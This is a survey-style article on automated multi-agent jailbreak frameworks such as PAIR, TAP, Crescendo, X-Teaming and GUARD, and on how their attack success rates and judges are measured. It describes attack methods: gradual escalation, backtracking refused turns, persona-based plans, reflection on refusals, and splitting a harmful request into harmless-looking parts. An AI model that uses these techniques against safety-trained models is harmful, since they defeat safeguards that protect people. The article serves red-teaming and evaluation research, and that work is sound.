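# Multi-agent jailbreak frameworks with memory, reflection and strategy selection

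## How one model tests another for jailbreaks, and how success is counted

A multi-agent jailbreak framework is an automated testing system in which several language models work together to find prompts that make another model break its safety rules. Developers train chat models to refuse some requests, such as those for disinformation or help with a crime. A jailbreak is an input that gets the model to answer such a request anyway. *Jailbroken* (2023) defines a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to try to elicit an on-topic response to a prompt P that a safety-trained model should refuse.

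Developers and researchers look for jailbreaks so that they can fix the weaknesses. This is part of red teaming, which in AI means any adversarial probing of a system for failures. The name goes back to American military simulations of the 1960s, which, according to *Operationalizing a Threat Model for Red-Teaming Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2024), were used to anticipate threats from the Soviet Union. *STAR* (2024) uses the definition from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which describes red teaming as a structured process for finding harmful capabilities, outputs or infrastructural threats.

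At first, people did most of this testing by hand. Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) came with a dataset of 38,961 attacks from human red-teamers. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), Perez, Huang and colleagues used one language model to write test questions for another, and a classifier (a model that sorts text into categories) to flag the offensive replies. They found tens of thousands of such replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters.

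Later systems keep the same basic parts. The *target* is the model or application under test. The *attacker* is the model that writes the prompts sent to the target. The *judge*, which may be a language model or a small classifier, scores the target's reply; some papers call it a verifier, evaluator or scorer. A *goal* is one benchmark request that the target should refuse. Under *black-box access*, the attacker receives only the target's text replies, not its weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or its training data.

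An *attacker team* divides the attack among several model roles. To show that the division helps, its designers have to compare the team with a simpler method. The usual choices are PAIR, TAP and Crescendo, which date from 2023 and 2024 and need only black-box access.

### The single-attacker pipeline

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduced Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR), a loop built around one attacker. Each round runs as follows.

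1. The attacker, whose standing instructions contain the goal, writes a candidate prompt and a short assessment of how it improves on earlier ones.
2. The target answers. It sees only the new prompt and none of the earlier attempts.
3. The judge reads the prompt and the reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak or 0 for a failure.
4. After a 1 the search stops. After a 0 the prompt, reply and score go into the attacker's conversation history, and the attacker tries again.

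PAIR runs many such conversations, or streams, in parallel. With N streams of at most K rounds each, the attacker can send the target at most N × K messages for one goal. This limit is its *query budget*. Chao and colleagues settled on 30 streams of 3 rounds, or at most 90 messages. They chose many short streams because most successes came in the first or second round, and additional rounds helped less and less. Beyond 50 rounds, performance fell because the attacker got stuck repeating itself.

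On 100 goals, with the open model Mixtral 8x7B as attacker, PAIR succeeded on 88% against Vicuna-13B, 73% against Gemini Pro, 51% against GPT-3.5 Turbo and 48% against a preview version of GPT-4. It succeeded on 4% against Llama 2 7B, 3% against Claude Instant 1.2 and none against Claude 2.1. These models are old, so the results are now useful only as a baseline. PAIR's main advance was that it needed far fewer queries than the leading alternative at the time, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG needed the target's weights and around 256,000 queries per goal, whereas PAIR's successful attacks on Vicuna took ten queries on average.

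The choice of attacker also affected the success rate. Against Vicuna, GPT-3.5 succeeded 69% of the time, compared with 78% when the much smaller Vicuna was the attacker. Chao and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5's safety training interfered, and that open models were easier to hold to the required output format.

### Branching, pruning and gradual escalation

Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP) turns PAIR's single line of revisions into a tree. In *Tree of Attacks*, Mehrotra, Zampetakis and colleagues (2023) had the attacker write four variations of each surviving prompt instead of one. An evaluator model discards variations that have drifted from the goal before they reach the target. The target answers the rest, the evaluator scores the answers from 1 to 10, and only the ten best prompts survive into the next round, for at most ten rounds. With one variation per prompt and no pruning, TAP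 reduces to PAIR. Mehrotra and colleagues relate the design to Tree of Thoughts, a method in which a language model explores several lines of reasoning and drops the weak ones.

Against GPT-4o, TAP succeeded on 94% of 50 goals with an average of 16.2 queries, and PAIR on 78% with 40.3. An ablation on GPT-4 Turbo removed TAP's off-topic filter and its branching one at a time to measure what each contributes. The full method succeeded on 84% of goals with 22.5 queries per goal. Without the filter, it succeeded on 72% and needed 55.4 queries. Without branching, it succeeded on 48%, even though the experimenters ran that variant 40 times per goal and counted the goal as a success if any run succeeded. So branching accounts for most of the gain in success, and the filter for most of the saving in queries.

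Some of TAP's lead over PAIR on Claude 3 Opus, where it scored 60% to PAIR's 24%, may reflect a larger query budget. TAP averaged 116.2 queries against that model, whereas PAIR's ceiling in this study was evidently 60, because it averaged exactly 60.0 against Llama 2 7B, where it never succeeded. The headline figures also call for some care because GPT-4 was both the evaluator that steered the search and the judge that scored the results, although human labels gave qualitatively similar results.

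PAIR and TAP look for a single message that works by itself, while Crescendo spreads the attack over a conversation. *Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) describes an attacker that opens with a harmless question related to the goal, then moves closer in small steps that each refer back to the target's last reply. The attack relies mostly on the target's own words. In a test on Llama 2 70B with a mild profanity goal and three questions, A, B and C, the model complied with B 36.2% of the time when B came first and 99.99% of the time when it followed A. It complied with C 99.9% of the time after A and B, but only 17.3% of the time after B alone.

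The automated version of Crescendo uses GPT-4 as the attacker and allows ten rounds per run. It keeps a log of the questions asked, with a summary and a score for each reply. One judge scores the replies, a second checks the first judge's reasoning, and a third looks for refusals. When the target refuses, the system deletes the refused question from the target's conversation history, keeps a note of it for the attacker, and tries another wording, up to ten times. This *backtracking* gives the attacker slightly more control than the black-box setting in *Jailbroken*, which forbids the attacker to alter the message history. Researchers still use Crescendo. For example, *PsychoPass* (2026) runs it with at most eight turns and two backtracks.

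### How many attempts a success rate allows

The standard measure for all these methods is the *attack success rate* (ASR), the share of goals on which a judge rules that the target complied. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) points out that the name is slightly misleading, because it suggests a share of attacks while papers report a share of goals, and that researchers can raise the ASR simply by allowing more attempts at each goal. ASR@k states the number of attempts explicitly, counting a goal as a success if at least one of k independent runs succeeds.

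Suppose that each run succeeds with probability 0.1. The chance that five independent runs all fail is 0.9⁵, or about 0.59, so the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 0.41.

A method with an ASR@1 of 10% therefore has an ASR@5 of 41% and an ASR@10 of 65%, without any improvement in the method. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, apply the same formula to single messages: if each has a 1% chance of success, at least one of 90 will succeed about 60% of the time. PAIR's full query budget is also 90, so a single run contains up to 90 chances, which is not apparent from the term "ASR@1".

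The formula assumes that runs are independent and goals are equally hard, but real goals vary in difficulty. If half the goals have a success probability of 0.2 and the other half cannot succeed, the average is still 0.1, but ASR@5 is 34%, and the rate cannot exceed 50% however many runs are made. Russinovich and colleagues ran four methods ten times on each of 50 goals against GPT-4 and reported the results both ways. The methods were Crescendo, PAIR, many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with sample exchanges, and the Contextual Interaction Attack, which writes a series of lead-up questions all at once.

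| Method | Average success over ten runs | At least one success in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% |
| Contextual Interaction Attack | 35.6% | 82% |

PAIR ranks second by average success rate but last by the share of goals reached at least once in ten runs. If every goal had the same 40% chance of success in each run, PAIR would have reached more than 99% of them in ten runs. Instead, it succeeded on only about three quarters of the goals and failed on the rest in every run. A method with more variety can have a lower average and still reach more goals, which is relevant when designers of attacker teams claim variety as an advantage.

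*The Great Pretender* (2026) considers a stricter success rate, under which a goal counts only if all k attempts succeed. An attack that works nine times in ten would score 59% at k = 5, compared with nearly 100% under the usual rule, which requires only one success. The stricter rate measures whether an attack is reliable, while the usual rule is suited to judging whether a persistent attacker will get through.

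Extra attempts help any method, so an elaborate attack ought to beat simply repeating the request. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 unmodified requests to Llama 2 7B, 50 times each at a high temperature (which makes the output more random), and got at least one success on 83% of them. The best jailbreak in an earlier study of the same requests had reached 88%, though with a different judge. The 83% probably overstates the danger, because many of the requests were not really harmful; some only asked about subscription models or dating apps. Nguyen and colleagues used 50 plainly harmful requests and an ordinary temperature. Llama 2 7B refused every one when asked once. When each request was repeated 100 times, the model gave at least one successful answer to half of them according to the study's strictest judge, and to about 42% according to an informal manual check.

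Papers therefore often report the average number of queries alongside ASR, but define it differently. Chao and colleagues average over successful goals only, while the TAP study also includes failures, so their figures cannot be compared directly. Neither average includes calls to the attacker and judge. *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) proposes a combined measure that discounts each success by the number of calls to the target, on the reasoning that every call gives the deployed system another chance to detect the attack and intervene.

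### What a judge counts as a success

An ASR also depends on how the judge decides whether an attack succeeded. In early papers, researchers often counted an attack as successful if the reply contained no stock phrases of refusal. In *HarmBench*, Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024) found at least nine different evaluation set-ups in earlier work, and showed that changing only the permitted length of the target's reply could shift ASRs by up to 30%.

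HarmBench uses the same goals, reply length (512 tokens, which are words or parts of words) and judge for every test. It has 510 goals, of which 400 are text only and 110 involve an image. The text goals comprise 200 standard requests, 100 that come with a supporting passage and 100 that ask for copyrighted text. The goals fall into seven subject categories, including cybercrime and harassment. The judge for everything except copyright is a fine-tuned version of Llama 2 13B. It counts a reply as a success if the target clearly attempted the task, even if the result is wrong, such as code that does not run. This rule prevents a weak model from looking safe merely because it is incompetent.

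StrongREJECT takes nearly the opposite view, that a useless answer is no better than a refusal. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, assembled 313 requests with checkable answers and a judge that gives partial credit:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2.

Here *refused* is 1 or 0. The judge rates specificity and convincingness from 1 to 5, and the formula rescales both ratings to run from 0 to 1. A reply that does not refuse and earns 4 for specificity and 3 for convincingness gets (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. A refusal gets 0 regardless of its other ratings. An average StrongREJECT score therefore measures the quality of the replies, and calculating an ASR requires a threshold score for counting a reply as a success.

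To test their judge, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 replies and compared the median rating with the verdicts of nine automated judges. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal-phrase matching overrated the replies by 0.48 on average and an early PAIR judge by 0.15. The two standard judges, HarmBench's classifier and the main StrongREJECT judge, were both within about 0.01 of the human ratings on average, even though they define success differently. The study also found that the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to make the answers worse, which explains why a judge that checks only for refusals overrates them. The PAIR attack was still among the most effective of 37 methods.

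An attack's measured success rate (ASR) can depend heavily on the judge and on the attack's budget. When Nguyen and colleagues ran a small version of PAIR, limited to nine replies, against Vicuna-7B, its ASR was 96% when judged by refusal phrases, 44% by a fine-tuned classifier and 34% by a language model using StrongREJECT's criteria. In a second test, they changed the budgets of two other attacks, and the one that had led by 64% to 32% then trailed by 16% to 66%. They changed both the number of parallel searches and the number of replies, so the test cannot separate the two effects, but it does show that a ranking of attacks means little unless their budgets are reported.

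More attempts also give the judge more chances to report a false success, and a system that stops at the first reported success will stop there. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 100 prompt–reply pairs and chose Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, for its low false-positive rate of 7%, though it missed 47% of the real jailbreaks. That 7% can't apply independently to each of PAIR's 90 replies, because almost every goal would then end in a false success, and PAIR scored zero against Claude 2.1. The false positives must cluster on borderline replies instead of outright refusals, and a good attacker produces many borderline replies.

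### What the single pipeline lacks

PAIR's most obvious limitation is that it has no lasting memory. The attacker's history starts empty for every goal, and the parallel streams share nothing while they run. Even if one strategy has failed on forty goals in a row against a target and another has worked on most of them, PAIR starts the next goal with no record of either. TAP also starts each tree afresh, and the automated Crescendo clears its log before every run, even when the goal is the same.

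PAIR's attacks also have little variety. Chao and colleagues gave the attacker three sets of instructions, built around role-playing, logical appeal and appeal to authority. When they tested each set separately, role-playing produced 82 of the 88 successes against Vicuna. A developer who trained a model to resist role-playing would therefore have blocked most of the attacks PAIR could find. TAP's branches produce more wordings, but the method doesn't require them to use different ideas.

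Finally, a single attacker model has to think of an approach, write the prompt, work out why it failed and decide whether to revise or abandon it, all within one growing conversation. TAP's evaluator does part of the checking, but it returns only a relevance verdict and a score, without explaining what went wrong.

The remedies used in multi-agent jailbreak frameworks come from research on language agents, which are language models that pursue a task over many steps. These remedies include separate planning, stores of past experience, and Reflexion, a technique in which a model writes down why an attempt failed and reads the note before the next one.

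## Splitting the attacker into roles

Each role in an attacker team has its own prompt or training. One role might choose the overall approach, another write the messages to the target, and a third rewrite the messages that fail. Each role gets its own selection of the available information, and other roles work from its output.

### What counts as a team

Researchers disagree about how much division of labor makes a jailbreak "multi-agent". *JailbreakZoo* (2024), a survey of jailbreak methods by Jin, Hu and colleagues, classes PAIR as "multi-agent-based" because several language models cooperate and adapt the attack to feedback. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026), a review of 228 red-teaming exercises and methods by Feffer, Qian and colleagues, uses a narrower definition. It describes PAIR, TAP and Crescendo as prompt-only pipelines and reserves "multi-agent" for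 systems that divide the attack and its optimization among roles.

The term "team" is more useful if it requires at least two roles, apart from the judge, that contribute content to the attack, such as a plan, a message, a diagnosis or a rewrite. Counting the judge would make the term cover almost the whole field, because nearly every automated attack needs something like a judge to signal when to stop. *SoK* (2026), a systematization of multi-turn jailbreaks, treats attacker, victim and judge as the standard roles. Under the narrower definition, PAIR has a single attacker, since its judge only reports success or failure. TAP comes closer to being a team because its evaluator discards off-topic drafts, but the evaluator doesn't write or advise.

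The roles can all run on the same model. *ATTCK-R* (Rahman, Rohde et al., 2026) builds an attacker from separately prompted modules that plan the conversation, update a summary of it, collect tactics and decide where to resume after a failure. These modules count as a team under the definition because each has its own instructions and input. PAIR's attacker does not, because it assesses its progress and writes a prompt in one reply, under one set of instructions. Modules like those in ATTCK-R are closer to functions in a program than to colleagues with their own aims, though the word "agent" can make them seem more independent.

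A single agent that calls tools is harder to classify as one attacker or a team. *AJAR* (Dou and Yang, 2026) puts one "auditor" model in charge of the attack and lets it call other functions as tools. When the auditor runs X-Teaming, an attack with four roles, the tools write a plan, write a message, improve the message, revise the plan and score the reply. The tools still perform the original roles, so this is a team with a coordinator added. *RedEvoAgent* (2026) gives one attacker model a toolbox and a "skill document", which the system revises as it gains experience. This is a single attacker unless the tools are themselves prompted models that plan or write.

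### How X-Teaming works

*X-Teaming* (Rahman, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) divides the work among a planner, an attacker, a judge (which the paper calls the verifier) and a prompt optimizer. Later studies often build on it or use it for comparison.

The planner, GPT-4o, runs before the conversation begins. For each goal it writes five sets of ten plans, and it receives the earlier sets as input when writing a new one to avoid repetition. Each plan has four parts: a persona for the attacker to adopt, a context that gives the persona's reason for asking, an approach that sets the general angle of the conversation, and a turn-by-turn path from a neutral topic to the goal.

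The attacker, the open model Qwen2.5-32B, carries out one plan at a time. It bases each message on the current step of the plan, the conversation so far and the judge's scores. The judge, again GPT-4o, rates every reply from 1 to 5, where 1 means a refusal or an irrelevant answer and 5 means full compliance. A plan succeeds as soon as any reply gets a 5.

After each turn, the system compares the new score, vₜ, with the previous one:

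- if vₜ ≥ vₜ₋₁, the conversation advances to the next step of the plan;
- if vₜ < vₜ₋₁, the prompt optimizer rewrites the message.

The optimizer uses TextGrad, which imitates the gradient descent used to train neural networks but works with text instead of numbers. A language model criticizes the message based on the reply and its score, and the optimizer then revises the message to address the criticism. By default, the optimizer has up to four tries per turn.

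Suppose plan A produces the scores 1, 2, 2, 1. The conversation advances after the first turn because there is no earlier score to fall below, after the second because the score rises, and after the third because it stays the same. On the fourth turn the score falls to 1, so the optimizer rewrites the fourth message. If a rewrite raises the score again, the attacker goes on to the fifth step. If the planned steps run out before any reply scores 5, and the conversation is still under its limit of seven turns, the planner adds steps but keeps the persona and context.

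The rule depends only on changes in the score, which suits plans that open with harmless questions. The answers to these questions are irrelevant to the goal and score 1, so a rule that required a high score would reject them. But a refusal also scores 1, so the rule as stated advances on a run of 1, 1, 1 whether the conversation is a slow approach or a series of flat refusals.

### Results and ablations

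Rahman and colleagues tested X-Teaming on HarmBench goals and compared it mainly with ActorAttack, an earlier method that builds a chain of questions around people and things connected to the goal. The standard settings were ten plans per goal, seven turns per plan and four tries for the optimizer. Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed the full settings of 50 plans, ten turns and five tries.

| Target | X-Teaming | ActorAttack |
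|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 98.1% | 68.6% |
| GPT-4o | 94.3% | 84.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, trained on SafeMTData | 91.8% | 21.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 87.4% | 42.1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 85.5% | 79.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 84.9% | 85.5% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (full settings) | 67.9% | 66.5% |

With the full settings, X-Teaming also reached a 96.2% attack success rate on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the newer Claude model was much easier to jailbreak than the older one.

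X-Teaming's lead over ActorAttack varies widely between targets. It is largest, at 70 points, on the version of Llama 3 trained on SafeMTData, a safety dataset from the ActorAttack project. Because that training targeted ActorAttack in particular, the gap mostly shows that the resistance did not carry over to a different attack. On Claude 3.5 Sonnet, X-Teaming led by only 1.4 points, even with five times the usual number of plans. Some of the comparisons may also involve different goals. X-Teaming's percentages are all consistent with a set of 159 goals, while ActorAttack's on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 8B are consistent with 200 goals but not 159, so Rahman and colleagues probably took those figures from the earlier study.

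If each rewrite goes to the target once, the standard settings allow up to 310 messages per goal and the full settings up to 2,750, compared with 90 for PAIR in its original test. None of the margins in the table comes from a comparison with equal message budgets.

GPT-4o judged the attack's progress to steer it and also decided whether it had succeeded. Rahman and colleagues found that its verdicts matched those of HarmBench's own classifier 84.5% of the time on average, and those of Llama Guard 3 69.1% of the time. The first figure is respectable, but it leaves room for a noticeable error in such high success rates. GPT-4o counted only 5.7% of goals as failures when it was also the target, so if the 84.5% average held there, most of the 15.5% of disagreements would be successes that the classifier rejected. By the classifier's count, the success rate would then be between about 79% and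 90%, instead of 94.3%.

Three ablations varied the number of plans, turns and optimizer tries, all using the SafeMTData version of Llama 3 8B and a small validation set. The percentages are all multiples of 1/41, so the set evidently had 41 goals, each worth 2.4 percentage points.

With the optimizer switched off and seven turns per plan, ten plans succeeded on 70.7% of goals and 40 plans on 97.6%. Going from 40 to 50 plans added nothing. Rahman and colleagues conclude that the attack needs enough variety in its strategies. However, 40 plans are also four times as many attempts as ten. If ten plans fail on 29.3% of goals, and further plans were merely independent repetitions, 40 would be expected to succeed on

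1 − 0.293⁴ ≈ 99%.

That is slightly more than X-Teaming achieved. Real goals differ in difficulty, so plain repetition would do worse than the formula predicts, and variety may well have helped. The ablation cannot show how much, because it did not compare 40 different plans with 40 runs of the same plan.

With ten plans and no optimizer, success also rose with the number of turns, from 19.5% at two turns to 92.7% at eight, then slipped to 87.8% at ten. Seven turns gave only 70.7% under otherwise identical settings. An eighth turn alone is unlikely to account for nine more successes out of 41 goals, so the results may vary considerably between runs.

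The third ablation comes closest to testing a role. With ten plans and seven turns, allowing the optimizer one try raised success from 70.7% to 92.7%. Two tries gave 97.6%, and three or four gave 90.2%. The gain from the first try is large enough to take seriously despite the small sample, but some of it may come from the extra messages the optimizer sends to the target.

Rahman and colleagues measured variety separately. They used an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how far apart pairs of texts were. X-Teaming's plans had an average diversity score of 0.702, compared with 0.278 for ActorAttack. For the messages sent to the target, the scores were 0.466 and 0.288. X-Teaming's messages were therefore less varied than its plans, but still more varied than ActorAttack's messages. A high score does not guarantee that the strategies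 differ in a way that matters to a defender, because two plans with different personas and settings can be far apart in meaning and still depend on the same weakness in the target.

AJAR's results suggest that X-Teaming's original division of labour lacked a coordinator that could edit the conversation. Dou and Yang ran the attack on 200 HarmBench goals against Llama 3.1 8B, first in its native form and then under their auditor, which could also backtrack. Success rose from 65.0% to 76.0%. The auditor's version succeeded on 47 goals that the native version missed, but missed 25 that the native version achieved. In 36 of those 47 cases, the auditor had deleted at least one exchange before the success. Both versions used X-Teaming's planner, writer and optimizer, so the improvement came from adding a coordinator with control over the transcript. The experiment does not show whether the coordinator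 needed to be a language model; Crescendo, for example, backtracks with a fixed rule.

### Other divisions of labour

X-Teaming separates planning from writing, and other frameworks divide the attack at different points. *GUARD* (Jin, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is an early example. It was designed to test whether models follow government guidelines, so its first role, the translator, turns a general guideline into specific questions that a model should refuse. The generator then writes a fictional scenario to put in front of the question, using fragments of known jailbreaks. Jin and colleagues had broken 78 jailbreaks into fragments and sorted them by eight characteristics, and the generator receives a random selection weighted toward common ones. An evaluator measures how similar the target's reply is to a standard refusal. If the two are too similar, an optimizer advises the generator on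 what to change, for up to ten rounds.

GUARD succeeded on 86.0% of 500 questions against Vicuna-13B, 80.0% against Llama 2 7B and 78.6% against GPT-3.5. PAIR scored 84.2%, 56.8% and 60.6%. These results are dated, and they probably overstated both methods' success even when they were new. When Jin and colleagues ran PAIR on the 100 goals that Chao and colleagues had used, it succeeded on 42% against Llama 2 7B, while Chao and colleagues had reported 4%. The two studies ran PAIR with different attackers and budgets, but the most likely reason for the gap is that Jin and colleagues defined success more leniently.

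GUARD's study removed each role in turn. Against Vicuna, success fell from 86.0% to 61.8% without the evaluator, 54.6% without the generator, 53.0% without the optimizer and 13.2% without the translator. Without the translator, the system sends the target items from a compliance checklist, which contain nothing harmful to elicit, and this would explain the low score. The translator writes the test questions and plays no part in the attack, so the 13.2% figure does not show that it is the most important role. On HarmBench, where the goals already exist, GUARD reached 87.0% against Vicuna with no translated questions.

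*GUARD* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a later version, kept the three attacking roles but replaced the translator with four roles that analyse a guideline, find situations in which it applies, write questions and review them. It succeeded on 70.8% of questions against GPT-4o and 68.2% against Claude 3.7. Disabling the generator reduced success against GPT-4 by 37.0%, and disabling the optimizer, which revises failed attempts, reduced it by 42.8%. The equivalent role also made a large difference in X-Teaming.

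Han, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Multi-Agent Optimization for Black-Box Jailbreak Attacks*, describe a more compact system, Experience-driven Multi-agent Jailbreak Optimization (EMJO), in which an attacker, an analyzer and a judge work in a loop of probing, evaluating and revising. EMJO has no separate planner, but a store of successful prompts and reusable strategy patterns, kept from one task to the next, does part of that job. On two sets of goals, the paper reports a success rate up to 11 points higher than earlier black-box methods, with up to 7.9 times fewer queries. Both figures are best cases for the complete system, and the store of prompts could save many queries even without any division of roles.

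Srivastav and Zhang split up the request itself. In *Safe in Isolation, Dangerous Together* (2025), Srivastav and Zhang describe a team with three roles:

1. A decomposer turns the request into a list of sub-questions that each look harmless.
2. An answerer deals with the sub-questions one at a time.
3. A combiner receives the original request and all the answers, and merges them into a single response.

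The same model fills all three roles, so it is both attacker and target. Srivastav and Zhang chose this design so that no success could be attributed to a model without safety training. The process runs once from start to finish, with no score to guide it.

The study tested six models on the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench, an older benchmark. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 9.0% when asked directly and 95.4% when the team handled the requests. The figures were 4.2% and 93.9% for Gemma 2 9B, and 6.5% and 77.5% for Vicuna-7B, the model most resistant to the team. The four rival methods were fixed techniques, such as putting the request in the past tense. One, a well-known role-playing prompt, equalled the team's 92.7% on Mistral Nemo. The main comparison did not include an adaptive attack such as PAIR.

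Srivastav and Zhang attribute the result to compartmentalization, in which each role sees only part of the task, so nothing triggers a refusal. That describes the answerer well, but the decomposer has to read the whole request to divide it, and the combiner sees the request along with all the answers. Two of the three roles therefore cooperated despite seeing the whole harmful request. Another possible explanation, also consistent with the success rates, is that safety training makes models wary of answering such a request but less wary of breaking it into parts or summarizing existing text.

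### Reasons for splitting, and the evidence for them

The most common argument for a team is specialization. A model with only one job can have detailed instructions for it, and a separate checker may notice mistakes that the writer missed. The role-removal experiments with GUARD and X-Teaming support part of this argument, and so does *JPRO* (2025), a team that attacks models which accept images as well as text. JPRO's modifier corrects prompts that drift from the goal. With the modifier disabled in attacks on GPT-4o, the prompts wandered off topic, the attack took more steps, and its highest success rate fell. TAP, which uses a single attacker, got a similar benefit from its off-topic filter.

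These experiments show that revising and checking are useful, but not that a separate role has to do them. Removing the optimizer from X-Teaming, for example, removes all the rewriting, along with the extra model calls and messages it involves. None of the role-removal experiments tests the separation itself, which would mean giving one model all the instructions, letting it plan, write, check and revise in a single conversation, and allowing it as many calls as the team.

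The comparison is harder still because a team's prompts contain much more guidance than a single attacker's, and guidance alone affects results. Feffer and colleagues ran 22,500 attacks on five open models with the same attack method (PAIR) and attacker model, changing only the instructions. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm in question. Short and long instructions both did better than those of medium length. A team could therefore beat a single attacker just because its prompts are better.

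Another argument for splitting the attacker into roles is that it allows shorter contexts. PAIR's attacker has to work from its whole history, whereas each role in a team can be given just what it needs. ATTCK-R's planning module, for example, works from the goal, a structured summary of the conversation, the stored tactics and the latest verdict. This is plausible, but none of these studies compares the same team with full and shortened contexts. Rahman and colleagues suggest that X-Teaming's success fell slightly between eight and ten turns because models lost track of a long history, but the difference was only two goals out of 41. X-Teaming's successful conversations with GPT-4o also fit easily within that model's context window, averaging 2,649 tokens, or about 2% of the limit.

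Splitting the attacker also allows different models to do different jobs. In X-Teaming, GPT-4o plans and judges while a smaller open model writes the messages. Rahman and colleagues chose the smaller model for its effectiveness, efficiency and cost. In one GUARD experiment, a single model filled all the roles, and success dropped when that model was different from the target. Jin and colleagues suggest that a different model cannot adapt as directly to the target's policies. The experiment did not test whether a team of different models does better or worse than a team that uses one model throughout. *JPRO* gives some reason to doubt that a team can save much money by using weaker models, since it reports that both its planner and its attacker need a strong model.

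The last argument for splitting the attacker is that it might get around models' refusals to help with an attack. According to *ATTCK-R*, most models with safety training decline to act as attackers, so researchers have to depend on whichever compliant model is available. A team might instead give the most objectionable work to a compliant model and the rest to a more capable one. X-Teaming divides the work between models, but its planner, GPT-4o, had to know the goal to write a plan for reaching it, so the split did not hide the purpose from the model most likely to object.

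Adding roles can also increase refusals. In *GuardVal* (2025), Llama 2 7B sometimes refused to give feedback as an evaluator, although that role sends nothing to the target, and the system had to start again with new prompts. Mistral 7B showed similar reluctance. Srivastav and Zhang's results are the best evidence that splitting a task can instead reduce refusals, because a single model with safety training completed every stage of a task that it usually refused as a whole. Their approach succeeded by making the individual jobs look harmless, which is different from assigning them to specialists.

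## How reflection diagnoses a failed attempt

GUARD and X-Teaming both succeeded much less often without the role that revises failed attempts. Revising well requires working out what went wrong. *Reflection* is a written diagnosis of why an attempt failed or worked, which the attacker reads before trying again.

Suppose an attacker uses strategy A, the target replies with a general history of the subject, and a judge scores the reply 2 out of 5. The score shows that the attempt fell short but not where, so the attacker still has to interpret the transcript. A reflection would state that the target accepted strategy A's framing but answered a milder question than the one the attacker wanted answered. The attacker could then keep A and change something else, whereas a flat refusal would give it more reason to switch to strategy B. Rewriting the prompt without stating a reason might also do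 better, but it would leave no lesson for later attempts.

In *InfoFlood* (2025), a separate agent diagnoses failed attempts and sorts them into three kinds. The target may refuse, discuss the task only in the abstract, or give an answer that looks compliant but has lost the harmful purpose because the rewrite disguised it too well. In *FORK* (2026), a study of defenses, the attacker's reflector also sets aside attempts that failed for technical reasons, such as malformed output or a crash. If no attempt has worked, the reflector can describe the failures and offer hypotheses, but it must not present any tactic as proven.

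### Reflexion and text "gradients"

The technique comes from research on language agents. Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023), in *Reflexion*, described a loop with four steps:

1. An actor model attempts the task.
2. An evaluator scores the attempt, often only as a success or failure.
3. A self-reflection model reads the attempt, the score and any earlier reflections, and writes down what went wrong and what to do differently.
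4. The note goes into a memory, usually limited to the last one to three notes, and the actor reads it at the start of the next trial.

The model's weights never change, so everything the agent learns between trials is in the notes. The agent eventually completed 130 of 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation.

Two of the experiments compared reflection with simpler alternatives. On 100 questions that required reasoning over several documents, reflection improved results by 8 percentage points more than storing a transcript of the last attempt did. The other tested GPT-4 on 50 hard programming problems, with and without tests that the model wrote for its own code.

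| Tests | Reflection | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | 60% |
| Yes | No | 60% |
| No | Yes | 52% |
| Yes | Yes | 68% |

Each 8-point gap is only four problems, so the pattern is at most suggestive. Without reflection, the model failed to fix the errors that tests exposed. Reflection without tests made results worse, apparently because the agent could not tell whether its code already worked and kept editing it. A jailbreak attacker has no test suite and must rely on a judge's opinion, which is weaker evidence than a failed test.

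Reflexion also failed on a simulated shopping site, where Shinn and colleagues stopped after four trials because the agent was not improving and its reflections were unhelpful. They concluded that the method cannot solve tasks that require a lot of diversity and exploration. Jailbreaking a well-defended target probably requires both, which is a reason to give an attacker that uses reflection a range of strategies.

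TextGrad, the method behind X-Teaming's optimizer, passes written criticism backwards through a chain of model calls. Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2024), in *TextGrad*, illustrate it with a prompt that produces a reply, which a model then evaluates. One call criticizes the reply in light of the evaluation. Another reads the prompt, the reply and that criticism, and explains how to improve the prompt. A final call rewrites the prompt:

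feedback on prompt = LLM(prompt, reply, feedback on reply)

new prompt = LLM(prompt, feedback on prompt).

TextGrad computes no derivatives, despite the comparison with gradient descent, and its steps are not guaranteed to lead to an improvement. It uses criticism immediately to edit a particular piece of text, whereas Reflexion carries lessons into a new trial. On a set of difficult programming problems, GPT-4o solved 23% unaided, 31% with Reflexion and 36% with TextGrad, even though only Reflexion had a worked example to follow.

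### A judge that reports more than a score

Most attack loops give the attacker one number per reply. Tan, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnose Before You Refine*, replaced it with a short report. Their method, Jev-Guided Strategy Bandit (JSB), uses a judge called Jev, which assigns probabilities to fixed answer options instead of writing text. In a single call, Jev assesses four things:

- **Stance:** whether the reply refuses, refuses but offers a safe alternative, deflects to a harmless question, complies, mixes refusal with compliance, merely restates the request, or is too unclear to classify.
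- **Relevance:** how directly the reply addresses the goal.
- **Specificity:** how concrete the content is.
- **Completeness:** how much of the request the reply fulfills.

JSB calculates its score from stance and specificity:

score = [P(comply) + P(mixed)] × specificity.

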